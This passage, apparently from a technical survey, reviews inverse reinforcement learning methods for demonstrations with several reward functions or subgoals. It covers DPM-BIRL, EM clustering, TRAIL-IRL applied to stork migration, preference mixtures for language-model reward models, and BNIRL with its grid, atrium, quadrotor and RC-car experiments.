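GPIRL and BNP-FIRL both assume that a single reward function explains all the demonstrations. But a taxi company's GPS records come from many drivers, and the same driver may hurry one day and not the next. Without labels, the observer doesn't know how many reward functions produced the trajectories.

Fitting one reward function to all the demonstrations averages the preferences of people who want different things. If half the players of a game collect coins and half avoid them, the fitted reward for a coin will be close to zero, which is wrong for both groups. Fitting a separate reward to each trajectory avoids this, but one trajectory may be too short to reveal much. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) compared these two approaches with clustering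 on a simulated highway where a person acted out four driving styles. Clustering made much better use of the data than either. The groups and the rewards depend on each other, so a method has to infer both together.

### A shared prior, or a fixed number of clusters

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward function but draws all the reward functions from a shared distribution, which the method also learns. In the main model, a reward function splits one unit of reward among the states, with a Dirichlet distribution as the prior on the split. (DPM-BIRL uses a Dirichlet process for a different purpose, to group demonstrations.) Each demonstrator also has a separate confidence parameter.

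Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws many candidate populations at random. From each candidate, it draws a reward and a confidence for every demonstration, then weights the candidate by how probable these draws make the recorded actions. With long demonstrations, almost no random candidate explains the actions well, so the algorithm becomes very inefficient. They therefore also use MCMC, and they propose an alternative model that first infers each demonstrator's policy and then puts a prior on how close that policy is to optimal.

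The experiments used random MDPs with one 50-step demonstration per task. As the number of tasks grew, the advantage of the shared prior increased, while an otherwise similar method that assumed a single reward for all tasks slowly got worse.

A shared prior works well when people's rewards vary around a common average, but it can lose information when people fall into distinct types. Suppose half the players value a coin at +1 and half at −1, and one player's trajectory gives an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5. A normal prior with the population's mean of 0 and variance of 1 pulls the estimate down to 0.4. A model with two types instead gives a 98% probability that this player values a coin at +1.

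Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do look for types. They fix the number of clusters K in advance and use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting mixtures. Each cluster j has reward weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the trajectories. After a random start, EM alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the probability zᵢⱼ that trajectory i belongs to cluster j, which is proportional to ρⱼ P(Xᵢ|θⱼ), where Xᵢ is the trajectory.
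2. Set each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the trajectories, and refit each θⱼ by running IRL on all the trajectories, with trajectory i counted zᵢⱼ times.

Given a new trajectory, the method computes the probability that it belongs to each cluster, averages the cluster rewards weighted by these probabilities, and finds the best policy for the average reward. A policy's expected value is linear in the reward, so this is the right choice if the new demonstrator belongs to one of the known clusters.

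EM can't choose the number of clusters, K, by itself, because adding a cluster never lowers the best achievable likelihood. In one test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran EM with K = 5 on 12 paths across a 5 × 5 grid, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. EM sorted the paths sensibly and divided ambiguous ones between clusters, but the five clusters contained only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. The copies did no harm here, but a person had to identify the two experts.

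### The model behind DPM-BIRL

Choi and Kim replace the fixed K with a Dirichlet process mixture. Their model of how the data arose has three stages:

1. A Chinese restaurant process with concentration α divides the trajectories into groups.
2. Each group k receives a reward function rₖ from the base distribution. In the experiments, rₖ is a list of feature weights, with independent normal or uniform priors.
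3. The demonstrator behind each trajectory chooses actions according to the BIRL likelihood, using the group's reward and a confidence η that everyone shares.

If c lists the group of every trajectory, the posterior is

P(c, r₁, …, r_K | X) ∝ P(c|α) ∏ₖ P(rₖ) ∏ₘ P(Xₘ|rₖ,η),

where the last product covers the trajectories in group k. K is the number of occupied groups and can change from one sample to the next. The reward can't change in the middle of a trajectory, a restriction that BNIRL, the subject of the next section, removes.

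The sampler alternates between regrouping the trajectories and adjusting the rewards. For trajectory m, with everything else held fixed, the probabilities are

P(join group k) ∝ nₖ P(Xₘ|rₖ,η) and P(start a new group) ∝ α P(Xₘ|r_new,η),

where nₖ counts the other trajectories in group k and r_new is a fresh draw from the prior. Suppose that the other trajectories form groups of three and two, and that α = 1. The table works out where the sixth trajectory goes.

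| Option | Size or α | Likelihood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of three | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 7% |
| Group of two | 2 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 89% |
| New group | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 4% |

The three prior probabilities are 50%, 33% and 17%. After accounting for the actions, the smaller group is the most probable because its reward function makes the trajectory 20 times as likely as the larger group's does.

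Choi and Kim's algorithm reaches these proportions without computing the whole table. It proposes a group drawn at random from the Chinese restaurant process and moves the trajectory there with probability min(1, ρ), where ρ is the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward divided by its likelihood under the current one. The algorithm always accepts a proposed move from the group of three to the group of two, but accepts the reverse move only 5% of the time.

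With longer trajectories, the likelihood is usually far more decisive than in this example. A reward that gives each of 40 recorded actions a probability of 0.7 makes the trajectory about 480 times as likely as a reward that gives each a probability of 0.6. Group sizes then matter only if two rewards predict nearly the same behaviour. Such large likelihood ratios also make it hard to open a new group, because a reward drawn at random from the prior is compared with rewards the sampler has already fitted to data.

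### Adjusting the rewards

To update a group's reward, Choi and Kim use the gradient of its posterior. Let f(r) be the prior density of r times the likelihood of all the trajectories in the group. The sampler proposes

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇log f(r) + τε,

where τ sets the step size and ε is standard normal noise. Suppose there is a single weight, currently 0, and f is a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient of log f is then 8. With τ = 0.3, the proposal has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so it usually moves towards the peak. A proposal without the gradient would be just as likely to move away.

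The acceptance rule corrects for this directional bias, so in the long run the sampler visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability instead of settling at the peak, as gradient ascent would. Each update also needs only one step, whereas EM solves a complete IRL problem for every cluster in every round.

### Placing a new trajectory

After sampling, Choi and Kim can estimate the reward behind a new trajectory without running the sampler again. Unlike EM, their rule allows for a new kind of demonstrator. The Chinese restaurant process again sets the prior odds, giving weight nₖ to the reward of group k and weight α to a new reward.

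The posterior mean of the new demonstrator's reward is then approximately

(1/Z) [ α P(X_new|r̂) r̂ + Σ nₖ P(X_new|rₖ) rₖ ],

where Z makes the weights add up to 1 and r̂ is the MAP estimate from the new trajectory alone. Choi and Kim average the sum over all their posterior samples.

The approximation treats r̂ as the only possible new reward, which gives the "new" option too much weight. The correct weight would use the likelihood averaged over all rewards under the prior, whereas r̂ is the reward that fits almost best. For example, with a single reward weight, a standard normal prior and a likelihood that peaks at a weight of 1 with a width of 0.1, the average is about 6% of the peak, so the rule overweights a new reward by a factor of about 16. This factor grows with each additional weight that the trajectory determines precisely. In practice, the rule will tend to favor a new reward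 even when an existing group would explain the trajectory well.

### Gridworld and highway results

Choi and Kim first used an 8 × 8 grid divided into 16 square regions, with one reward weight for each region. Every test had three reward functions, and each weight had a 20% chance of being non-zero. They varied the number of 40-step trajectories per reward function from 2 to 12 and averaged the results over 10 random instances.

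With few trajectories, neither DPM-BIRL nor EM grouped the trajectories well, and both had about the same EVD as running BIRL separately on each trajectory. With more data, both improved on separate BIRL, and DPM-BIRL had a clearly lower EVD than EM, whether EM had 3, 6 or 9 clusters. Since 3 was the correct number, not knowing K can't explain EM's worse results. Choi and Kim attribute these to EM's tendency to stop at local optima, which suggests that much of DPM-BIRL's advantage came from its sampler. DPM-BIRL also converged in much less CPU time in a test with 10 trajectories per reward.

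The highway test had three simulated drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over 10 data sets, with standard errors for the EVD on the original trajectories.

| Method | EVD | Clusters found | EVD, new trajectories |
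|---|---|---|---|
| Separate BIRL | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters. It often put two drivers in one cluster and left another unused, and a reward that averages a careful driver with one who seeks collisions is bad for both. With six clusters, EM had enough extra clusters to keep the drivers separate. Practitioners using EM are therefore better off setting K too high and removing duplicates afterwards, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did.

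Grouping the trajectories reduced the EVD from 0.52 with separate BIRL to 0.35 with DPM-BIRL, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if the errors are independent. The gain was modest because each reward had only six weights, and a single 40-step trajectory was nearly enough to estimate them. Grouping should help more when each trajectory is short or the reward has many weights, provided there are enough trajectories to find the groups.

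### Mario's four players

For a harder problem, Choi and Kim collected three trajectories from each of four *Mario Bros* players. The expert was good at collecting coins and killing enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and "Speedy Gonzales" avoided both and ran for the end of the level. They had a simulator but not the transition probabilities, so they used a model-free IRL method within the mixture. The table lists the cluster assigned to each trajectory, and the cluster numbers are only labels.

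| Player | DPM-BIRL | EM, K = 4 | EM, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Speedy Gonzales | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Choi and Kim report that DPM-BIRL misplaced only one trajectory, the coin collector's first, which it grouped with the expert's. It also split the enemy killer's trajectories between clusters 3 and 4, so it found five groups for four players. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. DPM-BIRL's grouping scores 0.63, but would have scored 0.75 if the coin collector's trajectory had been the only error. Both EM groupings score 0.33, even though Choi and Kim restarted EM 100 times.

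The learned rewards suggest that the two clusters differ only in degree. Both have a weight of 1.00 for killing an enemy, but the weight for collecting a coin is −1.00 in cluster 3 and −0.42 in cluster 4. When Choi and Kim ran policies based on these rewards, the two policies collected almost the same number of coins on average (7.55 and 7.85), while the cluster 3 policy killed more enemies (2.80 against 1.90). The odd trajectory probably did differ from the killer's other two, since EM also separated it from them. The split would do little harm to predictions of play, but it gives the wrong number of player types.

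### Can it count the experts?

Choi and Kim present the freedom from specifying the number of reward functions as an advantage of their method. The prior has its own expectation about this number, however. For M trajectories, the expected number of groups is

Σ α / (α + i − 1), summed over i = 1, …, M.

At α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 3.1 for the 12 Mario trajectories and 2.8 for the 9 highway trajectories. Choi and Kim don't give their value of α, but if it was near 1, the prior mean in the highway test was already close to the correct answer of three. Data from one driver, or from eight, would have been a much better test of whether the method can infer the number of groups.

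Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented DPM-BIRL and tested it on a 10 × 10 objectworld with 20 trajectories. Half came from a demonstrator who liked red objects and disliked blue ones, and half from one with the opposite tastes. With α = 5, the expected number of groups under the prior was about 8.5, far from the true number of two. In the main run of 500 sweeps, the sampler still settled on two groups and put every trajectory in the right one.

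A run in the tuning experiments did worse, with three groups and an adjusted Rand index of only 0.46 after 300 sweeps with the same α and step size. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the sampler needs more sweeps, but their main run had found the two groups by about sweep 250. The result seems to depend on the random seed as well as the number of sweeps. With a third demonstrator, the index was only between 0.48 and 0.58, and changing α didn't help. On one grid, the sampler found three groups for about 100 sweeps and then kept merging two of them, because the demonstrators' paths overlapped too much to tell them apart.

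Correct groups don't guarantee correct rewards either. Katupilla and Lakshminath scale the true and learned weights to length 1 and report an average distance of 1.355 between them in the successful run. Two vectors of length 1 at that distance are about 85 degrees apart, so the learned weights are nearly perpendicular to the true ones. Some of this difference may be harmless, because the grid had no blue or yellow objects and some weights therefore had no effect on behaviour. But such a large distance is hard to reconcile with their claim that the method recovered two correct reward functions.

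Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that more data does not fix miscounting. If the data come from a mixture with a finite number of components and α is fixed, the posterior probability of the correct number does not converge to 1 as the sample grows. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, from the same year, they show that when the data come from a single normal distribution, the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the inconsistency theorem to other mixture priors.

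This happens because the Chinese restaurant process favors very unequal groups. If 100 demonstrations form exactly two groups, the prior probability that one group contains a single demonstration is about 20% for any α, while the probability of an even split is 0.4%. The prior therefore penalizes splitting off one slightly unusual demonstration only slightly, and a large data set contains many such demonstrations. Posterior samples tend to contain the real groups plus a few tiny extra ones, much like the enemy killer's lone third trajectory.

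The theorem covers discrete data if some outcome is possible under every component. DPM-BIRL meets this condition when the MDP is finite and the trajectories have equal length, because a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability. So if α is fixed, the method can't be relied on to find the true number of reward functions, even with unlimited demonstrations.

*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that giving α a prior, instead of fixing its value, can fix the problem. As the data accumulate, the posterior for α shrinks towards zero, which increasingly penalises extra groups. The main theorem requires a suitable prior on α, such as some gamma distributions or a uniform distribution on a bounded interval. Each component must also have bounded support, and the components must be completely separated, so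 that no observation could have come from two of them. The problem remains under these same conditions if α is fixed.

Soft-optimal demonstrators could produce any possible trajectory under any reward, so they violate the separation condition, and the inconsistency theorem applies to them. Ascolani and colleagues suggest that a prior on α may help beyond the cases they prove. Such a prior seems a sensible default for DPM-BIRL, but their theorem does not cover that model.

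With a dozen or a few hundred trajectories, this problem may matter less than a wrong model of the clusters themselves. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary data sets, using simulations and gene-expression data. They found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimate the number of clusters only to a limited degree, and that a good method of summarising the samples may correct this. A wrong model of the clusters caused much more serious overestimation, including in mixtures with an explicit prior on the number of components, which do find the correct number when the model is right.

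A misspecified model is probably the bigger problem for IRL. People don't choose actions exactly as the BIRL likelihood assumes, and their rewards may depend on features that the designer left out. As data accumulate, the mixture can add reward functions to fit behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise capture. Its predictions may improve even as the number of groups becomes meaningless.

### Separating goals from randomness

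One such error arises in DPM-BIRL because all demonstrators share the same confidence η, although people with the same goals may pursue them more or less consistently. Behaviour depends only on the product of η and the reward's scale, so DPM-BIRL can represent a more consistent demonstrator by multiplying the reward weights by a constant. It then puts the more and less consistent demonstrators in different groups even though their goals are the same.

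Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, separate the two. They fix the overall size of every reward and give each trajectory a temperature λ, which corresponds to 1/η, so a higher temperature means more random choices. Their mixture has K rewards and H temperatures, and any reward can occur with any temperature. They fit it by a form of EM and choose K and H by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a good fit but penalises each extra parameter. The method is not nonparametric, because it finds the number of groups by fitting every candidate and comparing them.

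Zhu and colleagues applied it to the autumn migration of white storks. The data were 140 trajectories from 79 birds on a map of 7,893 cells, and each trajectory covered one bird's movements in one year. The table gives each model's BIC minus the lowest BIC, so lower is better.

| Rewards | 1 temperature | 2 temperatures | 3 temperatures | 4 temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 710.68 | 281.33 | 220.21 | 178.21 |
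| 2 | 290.81 | 82.42 | 43.69 | 42.78 |
| 3 | 179.08 | 32.33 | 1.75 | 21.89 |
| 4 | 198.16 | 24.68 | 0.00 | 13.78 |
| 5 | 203.96 | 47.40 | 24.82 | 5.73 |

The evidence for several temperatures is overwhelming, but the number of rewards is much less certain. Four rewards score better than three on the criterion by only 1.75 (odds of roughly 2.4 to 1), and three score better when there is a single temperature. The smallest of the four reward groups contains only six trajectories.

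The models with one temperature do so badly partly because they can't scale their rewards up or down. DPM-BIRL can, so it could fit the variation in temperature by using more groups. The 140 trajectories fall into nine combinations of reward and temperature, and DPM-BIRL might need a separate reward for each. It could then predict the birds' behavior well but infer nine sets of preferences where TRAIL-IRL infers four.

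Zhu and colleagues didn't use the birds' ages to fit the model, so age provides a check on the groups. The average age was 0.17 years in a group that flew south-west and 2.40 years in a group that mostly stayed in the north. After adjusting for sex and calendar year, each extra year of age raised the probability of belonging to the northern group by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 16.3). Earlier research likewise found that Portuguese storks migrated to Africa less often as they grew older. The age pattern is evidence that the groups really differ, but it can't show whether there are three or four.

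The temperatures are harder to interpret. Storks with higher temperatures tended to be farther ahead on the route, and Zhu and colleagues connect this with evidence that leading storks search for rising air while followers copy them. If that is right, some of the leaders' apparent randomness is a purposeful search for rising air, which the model's five features don't capture because they describe only location and staying put.

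In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, BIC recovered the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs. The stork trajectories were much shorter, averaging 74 daily movements. Zhu and colleagues also prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures and the number of each. For a model of the size they chose for the storks, the theorem guarantees this at 189,431 steps. Shorter trajectories may well be enough, since the bound is only a sufficient condition, but the theorem does not cover the stork data.

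*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues combined the Dirichlet process with a different IRL method, MaxEnt IRL, in 2021. It also describes another group's use of the EM approach to sort students by their learning behaviour. According to the paper, most methods for multiple intentions, including the one for students, can't handle large continuous state spaces.

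### People who disagree about a chatbot's answers

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train reward models on people's choices between two answers. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, has the same choice rule as Park and Collins's method for assistive devices, but developers usually fit one reward to all annotators. If half the annotators choose a blunt answer over a gentle one 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the blunt answer is chosen 50% of the time in the pooled data. The fitted reward is then the same for both answers, as it would be if every annotator were indifferent.

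*MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward with a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. One group's preferences might count for more on medical questions and another's on requests for fiction. The number of groups, K, is fixed, as in EM clustering.

Grouping people is harder here than grouping trajectories, because one comparison contains very little information. In the example above, one answer from each annotator isn't enough to distinguish two opposed camps from an indifferent population, but two similar comparisons from the same person are. Members of the two camps would give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and indifferent people in 50%. A data set that doesn't record who made each choice loses this evidence, and the model has to rely on differences between prompts instead.

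*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does not estimate a number of groups. It models each type of person's reward as a weighted sum of known features, with weights drawn from an unknown population that may be continuous. The aim is to train one model that infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. The approach resembles Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shared prior. If tastes vary continuously, there is no true number of groups, and any number a clustering method returns will depend partly on how much data it had.

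## Explaining one demonstration by many subgoals (BNIRL)

DPM-BIRL allows different trajectories to have different rewards, but each trajectory has a single reward throughout. This is a poor fit for tasks with several stages. For example, a courier who drives to a depot, then to a customer and then home may pass the same junction three times and turn a different way each time.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) applies the Chinese restaurant process (CRP) to single actions instead of whole trajectories. Its method, BNIRL, assigns each observed state-action pair to a group and gives each group a simple reward, such as one for reaching a particular state. The CRP prior allows any number of groups but favours a small number.

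### The model

A subgoal g is a single state, and its reward function is

R_g(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise,

where c is a positive constant. An agent in state s that is pursuing g chooses action a with probability P(a|s,g), which is the BIRL likelihood with confidence η and with Q⋆ computed for the reward R_g. The model generates the i-th observed action in three steps:

1. The agent, in state sᵢ, picks an existing group or a new one by the CRP, with the earlier actions as the customers and concentration α.
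2. If the group is new, it receives a subgoal drawn from a prior P(g).
3. The agent draws its action from P(a|sᵢ,g), using the group's subgoal.

(In Michini and How's own notation, α is the confidence and η the concentration.) If zᵢ is the group of action i, the joint probability of everything is

P(O,z,g) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g_zᵢ) · P(z) · ∏ⱼ P(gⱼ),

where O is the set of observed pairs and P(z) is the CRP probability of the grouping.

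The model takes the visited states as given and explains only the action taken in each. It also ignores the order of the actions, so shuffling a recording would not change the posterior.

Michini and How also define a feature subgoal, which rewards every state with a particular list of feature values, so a subgoal can be a kind of place instead of one location. But a state must match the whole list. If the features are "near A", "near B" and "near C", then being near A and B has to be split into two subgoals, one with C nearby and one without, even if C is irrelevant. BNIRL has no equivalent of the vector x that BNP-FIRL uses to switch off irrelevant features.

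### A path to two corners

This example uses a 5 × 5 grid whose bottom-row cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The demonstrator starts in cell 3, walks to the right corner (cell 5), then walks back to the left corner (cell 1) and stays there. That gives seven state-action pairs. The agent can step left, right, up or down within the grid, or stay put, and its moves always succeed. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a state d steps from the subgoal has value 10 × 0.9ᵈ. The table gives the probability of each action when each corner is the subgoal, with a confidence of 3.

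| Cell and action | Subgoal: right corner | Subgoal: left corner |
|---|---|---|
| 3, right | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 4, right | 0.93 | 0.014 |
| 5, left | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 4, left | 0.005 | 0.87 |
| 3, left | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 2, left | 0.014 | 0.93 |
| 1, stay | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The best single subgoal among the visited cells is the left corner. It explains the last five actions well but makes the first two look like bad mistakes, so the probability of the whole path is 0.00007. Assigning the first two actions to the right corner and the other five to the left raises the probability to 0.46, about 6,800 times as high.

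A more complicated reward would not fix this. The demonstrator moves right from cells 3 and 4 on the way out and left from the same cells on the way back, but any fixed reward gives each action in a cell the same probability both times. If moving right from cell 4 has probability p, moving left has probability at most 1 − p, so the joint probability of the two moves is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼. The same bound holds for cell 3, so the four moves have a joint probability of at most 1/16 under any fixed reward, compared with 0.66 under the two subgoals.

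The prior penalises the extra subgoal. At α = 1, the CRP gives a single group of seven probability 1/7 and this particular split 1/210, so the split is 30 times less likely under the prior. If the prior on subgoals is uniform over the five visited cells, the second subgoal lowers the prior probability by another factor of 5. The posterior still favours the split by about 6,800 / 150 ≈ 46 to 1.

BNIRL does not always split a path that turns a corner. Suppose the demonstrator walks along the bottom row from cell 1 to cell 5 and then up the right-hand side to the top corner. This is a shortest route to the top corner, so a subgoal there makes each step to the right about half as likely as a subgoal at cell 5 would. Adding a subgoal at cell 5 therefore makes the four steps to the right about 16 times more likely, but the prior penalizes a second subgoal by a factor of about 2,500.

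### How the sampler finds the split

Nobody can check every grouping of a long recording, so Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown at a time with the rest held fixed. The sampler starts with all the actions in one group and a random subgoal. Each sweep has two parts:

1. Redraw the subgoal of every group. Candidate g has probability proportional to P(g) times the product of P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g) over the actions in the group.
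2. Redraw the group of every action, as DPM-BIRL does for whole trajectories. A group's weight is the number of other actions in it (or α for a new group with a freshly drawn subgoal) times the probability of the action under its subgoal.

(Michini and How print a sum over the group's actions in the formula for the subgoals, but their joint probability implies a product.)

In the example, the first redraw almost certainly picks the left corner as the subgoal for all seven actions. The sampler then resamples the group of the first action, moving right from cell 3. Staying with the other six actions has weight 6 × 0.009 ≈ 0.05. If the subgoal drawn for a new group is the right corner, the new group has weight 1 × 0.90, so the action moves there with probability 94%. For the next action, moving right from cell 4, the large group has weight 5 × 0.014 ≈ 0.07 and the new one has weight 1 × 0.93,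 so this action usually joins the new group too.

The fresh draw could also have been cell 4, which explains the first move just as well. The next sweep would then probably change the subgoal to the right corner. Given both moves to the right, the right corner has a probability of 94% and cell 4 has 6%, because an agent whose subgoal was cell 4 would probably have stopped there.

Michini and How prove that, if the model generated the data, the most frequent sample converges to the MAP estimate as the number of sweeps grows. This guarantee covers only the sampler and does not imply that more demonstrations will reveal the true number of subgoals. The inconsistency results for Dirichlet process mixtures with fixed α give reason to doubt that they will.

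### Why the candidates are states the demonstrator visited

Most IRL methods search a continuous space of rewards and solve the MDP again for each one they try. BNIRL considers only one reward per candidate subgoal, so it can solve the MDP for every candidate before sampling begins and look up the results afterwards. The solutions are independent, so they can be computed in parallel.

Michini and How shorten the list further by allowing only states that appear in the demonstrations. In the example, this leaves 5 candidates out of 25 cells. In a continuous state space, which has infinitely many possible subgoals, the same restriction makes the list finite.

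The restriction assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by a good route. It therefore excludes the demonstrator's goal if the attempt fails or the recording stops too early. If a camera loses sight of a pedestrian halfway to the exit, BNIRL can't select the exit as the subgoal and will probably select the pedestrian's last recorded position.

BNIRL also cannot represent penalties, such as one for speeding near the police, because c is positive and a subgoal can therefore only attract the agent. At best, it could reproduce a detour around a bad area by adding subgoals along the detour, but these would be useless if the bad area moved. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address part of this problem by giving each subgoal its own constraints, such as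 keeping a tool aligned with an axis. They report better results than earlier IRL methods and demonstrate the model on two tool tasks with a robot arm.

### Three tests on a grid

Michini and How ran three experiments on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. The discount factor γ was 0.99. The demonstrator always acted optimally. They measured the 0–1 policy loss, the number of observed actions that differ from the learned policy's, and averaged it over 25 runs.

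In the first experiment, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. The loss reached its minimum after about 40 sweeps, and by 100 sweeps the most probable sample had all three subgoals in the right cells. Some actions that suited more than one subgoal were still moving between groups.

The second experiment was meant to suit the competing methods. The true reward was a randomly weighted sum of six distances, and the data were five demonstrations of 15 actions from the same starting cell. Michini and How compared BNIRL with maximum-margin planning, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, and Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches how often the demonstrator encounters each feature. All of them reached the same minimum loss. The running times in the table are from Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013).

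| Method | Set-up (s) | Each iteration (s) | Iterations needed | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 |

BNIRL spends nearly all its time solving MDPs in advance. Its total time is similar to that of Abbeel and Ng's method because Michini chose an example in which the two would take about equally long. He expects BNIRL to be faster when there are few demonstrations and many subgoals, and slower when there are many demonstrations and only one reward, since BNIRL must solve another MDP for each newly visited state.

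In the last experiment, the demonstrator made a round trip through four subgoals, the last of which was the starting cell. BNIRL found all four, while the loss of the other three methods never converged. Those methods had little chance of succeeding, because no fixed reward on states makes a round trip strictly better than standing still. An agent that can stay where it is gains nothing by leaving the most rewarding cell on its route. Michini and How acknowledge that a single reward could explain the loop only if it included time.

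The score also favours BNIRL because it covers only the observed actions, and BNIRL uses those same actions to assign each one to a subgoal. Michini and How probably scored each action against its assigned subgoal. If so, a low loss shows that the subgoals can account for the recorded actions, but not that they can predict new ones. None of the three experiments includes a transfer test.

### Larger state spaces

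Solving the MDP exactly for every visited state soon becomes too slow. Michini's thesis offers two approximations to the action likelihood. One uses real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which computes values only for a sample of states. The sample starts with the demonstrated states and those within one move of them. The algorithm finds the best policy within this sample, simulates it from a demonstrated state, and adds any new states it reaches and their neighbours. It repeats these steps until the simulation reaches no new states.

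On grids with 100 to 1,000,000 cells, RTDP was slower than solving the MDPs exactly for small problems, but roughly ten times as fast beyond about 1,000 cells. Its policy loss was only slightly higher. Abbeel and Ng's method also ran much faster with RTDP, so this gain is not specific to BNIRL. Solving the MDPs in parallel gave a further speed-up that does depend on BNIRL's fixed list of candidates, but the parallel version used 25 processor cores.

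Michini concludes that the amount of computation now depends on the size of the demonstrations, not the size of the state space. In practice, demonstrations often grow with the state space. A trip between two random cells takes about 5 moves on a 10 × 10 grid and about 470 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, even with diagonal moves allowed, and nearly every move adds a candidate subgoal.

The other approximation needs no value function. It assumes that a simple controller can already steer towards any given point, and compares the demonstrator's action with the controller's:

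P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(−η ‖a − a_CL‖),

where a_CL is what the controller would do in state s to reach g. Michini's controller just sets a velocity in the direction of g − s. Michini, How and Cutler (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, state that their modifications avoid both computing an optimal value function and dividing the state space into cells. Of the two approximations in the thesis, only the controller achieves both.

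Michini tested the controller version on 1,000 observations of people crossing a university atrium. Most walked from one corner to one of four places, and BNIRL found a subgoal at each of the four. It also found a fifth subgoal, which Michini attributes to noise in the estimated velocities.

He then taught manoeuvres to a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors. A person carried the switched-off quadrotor while cameras recorded its motion 20 times a second. For a path with four corners, BNIRL found a subgoal at each corner, and a second quadrotor flew through them as waypoints, closely following the original path. When the person moved between the corners of a square at random, BNIRL still found only those four subgoals. A flip needed only two, one at the bottom and one at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down. Sampling took about 3 seconds. This is an impressive result for a real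 robot, but it relied heavily on the existing flight controller, since two waypoints don't describe how to perform a flip.

BNIRL treats every recorded sample as a separate choice. Sampling the same path at twice the rate would roughly square the likelihood ratio between two explanations, so the number of subgoals it infers depends partly on the sampling rate.

### Subgoals as states of motion

When no suitable controller exists, Michini uses Gaussian process subgoal reward learning (GPSRL). Each subgoal reward is a GP with a single data point, a positive reward at a demonstrated state. Its mean is GPIRL's formula with one inducing point, which gives a smooth bump of reward that extends to nearby states. The method drops candidate subgoals that lie too close to another, estimates Q⋆ for the rest with GP-based dynamic programming, and then samples as BNIRL does. GPSRL needs a model of how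 actions change the state.

The BIRL likelihood divides by a sum over the actions, but GPSRL divides by the largest term:

P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(η Q⋆(s,a)) / max exp(η Q⋆(s,a′)).

This is convenient when actions are continuous, but it has a side effect that Michini doesn't discuss. If all actions are equally good for reaching a subgoal, as they nearly are when the subgoal is very far away, every action gets the maximum score of 1. Dividing by a sum over five actions would instead give each a score of only 0.2. The rule can therefore favour a subgoal that gives almost no information about what the agent will do.

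Michini tested GPSRL on a radio-controlled car. The state consisted of the car's forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate and wheel speed, so a subgoal was a way of moving instead of a place. From 30 seconds of driving, the method found six subgoals, which Michini labelled stop, straight, left turn, right turn, left drift and right drift. With ten more recordings of the same kinds of driving, it still found about six. He also had the car perform three of the manoeuvres by itself and reports a close match with the demonstration, though he gives no error figure.

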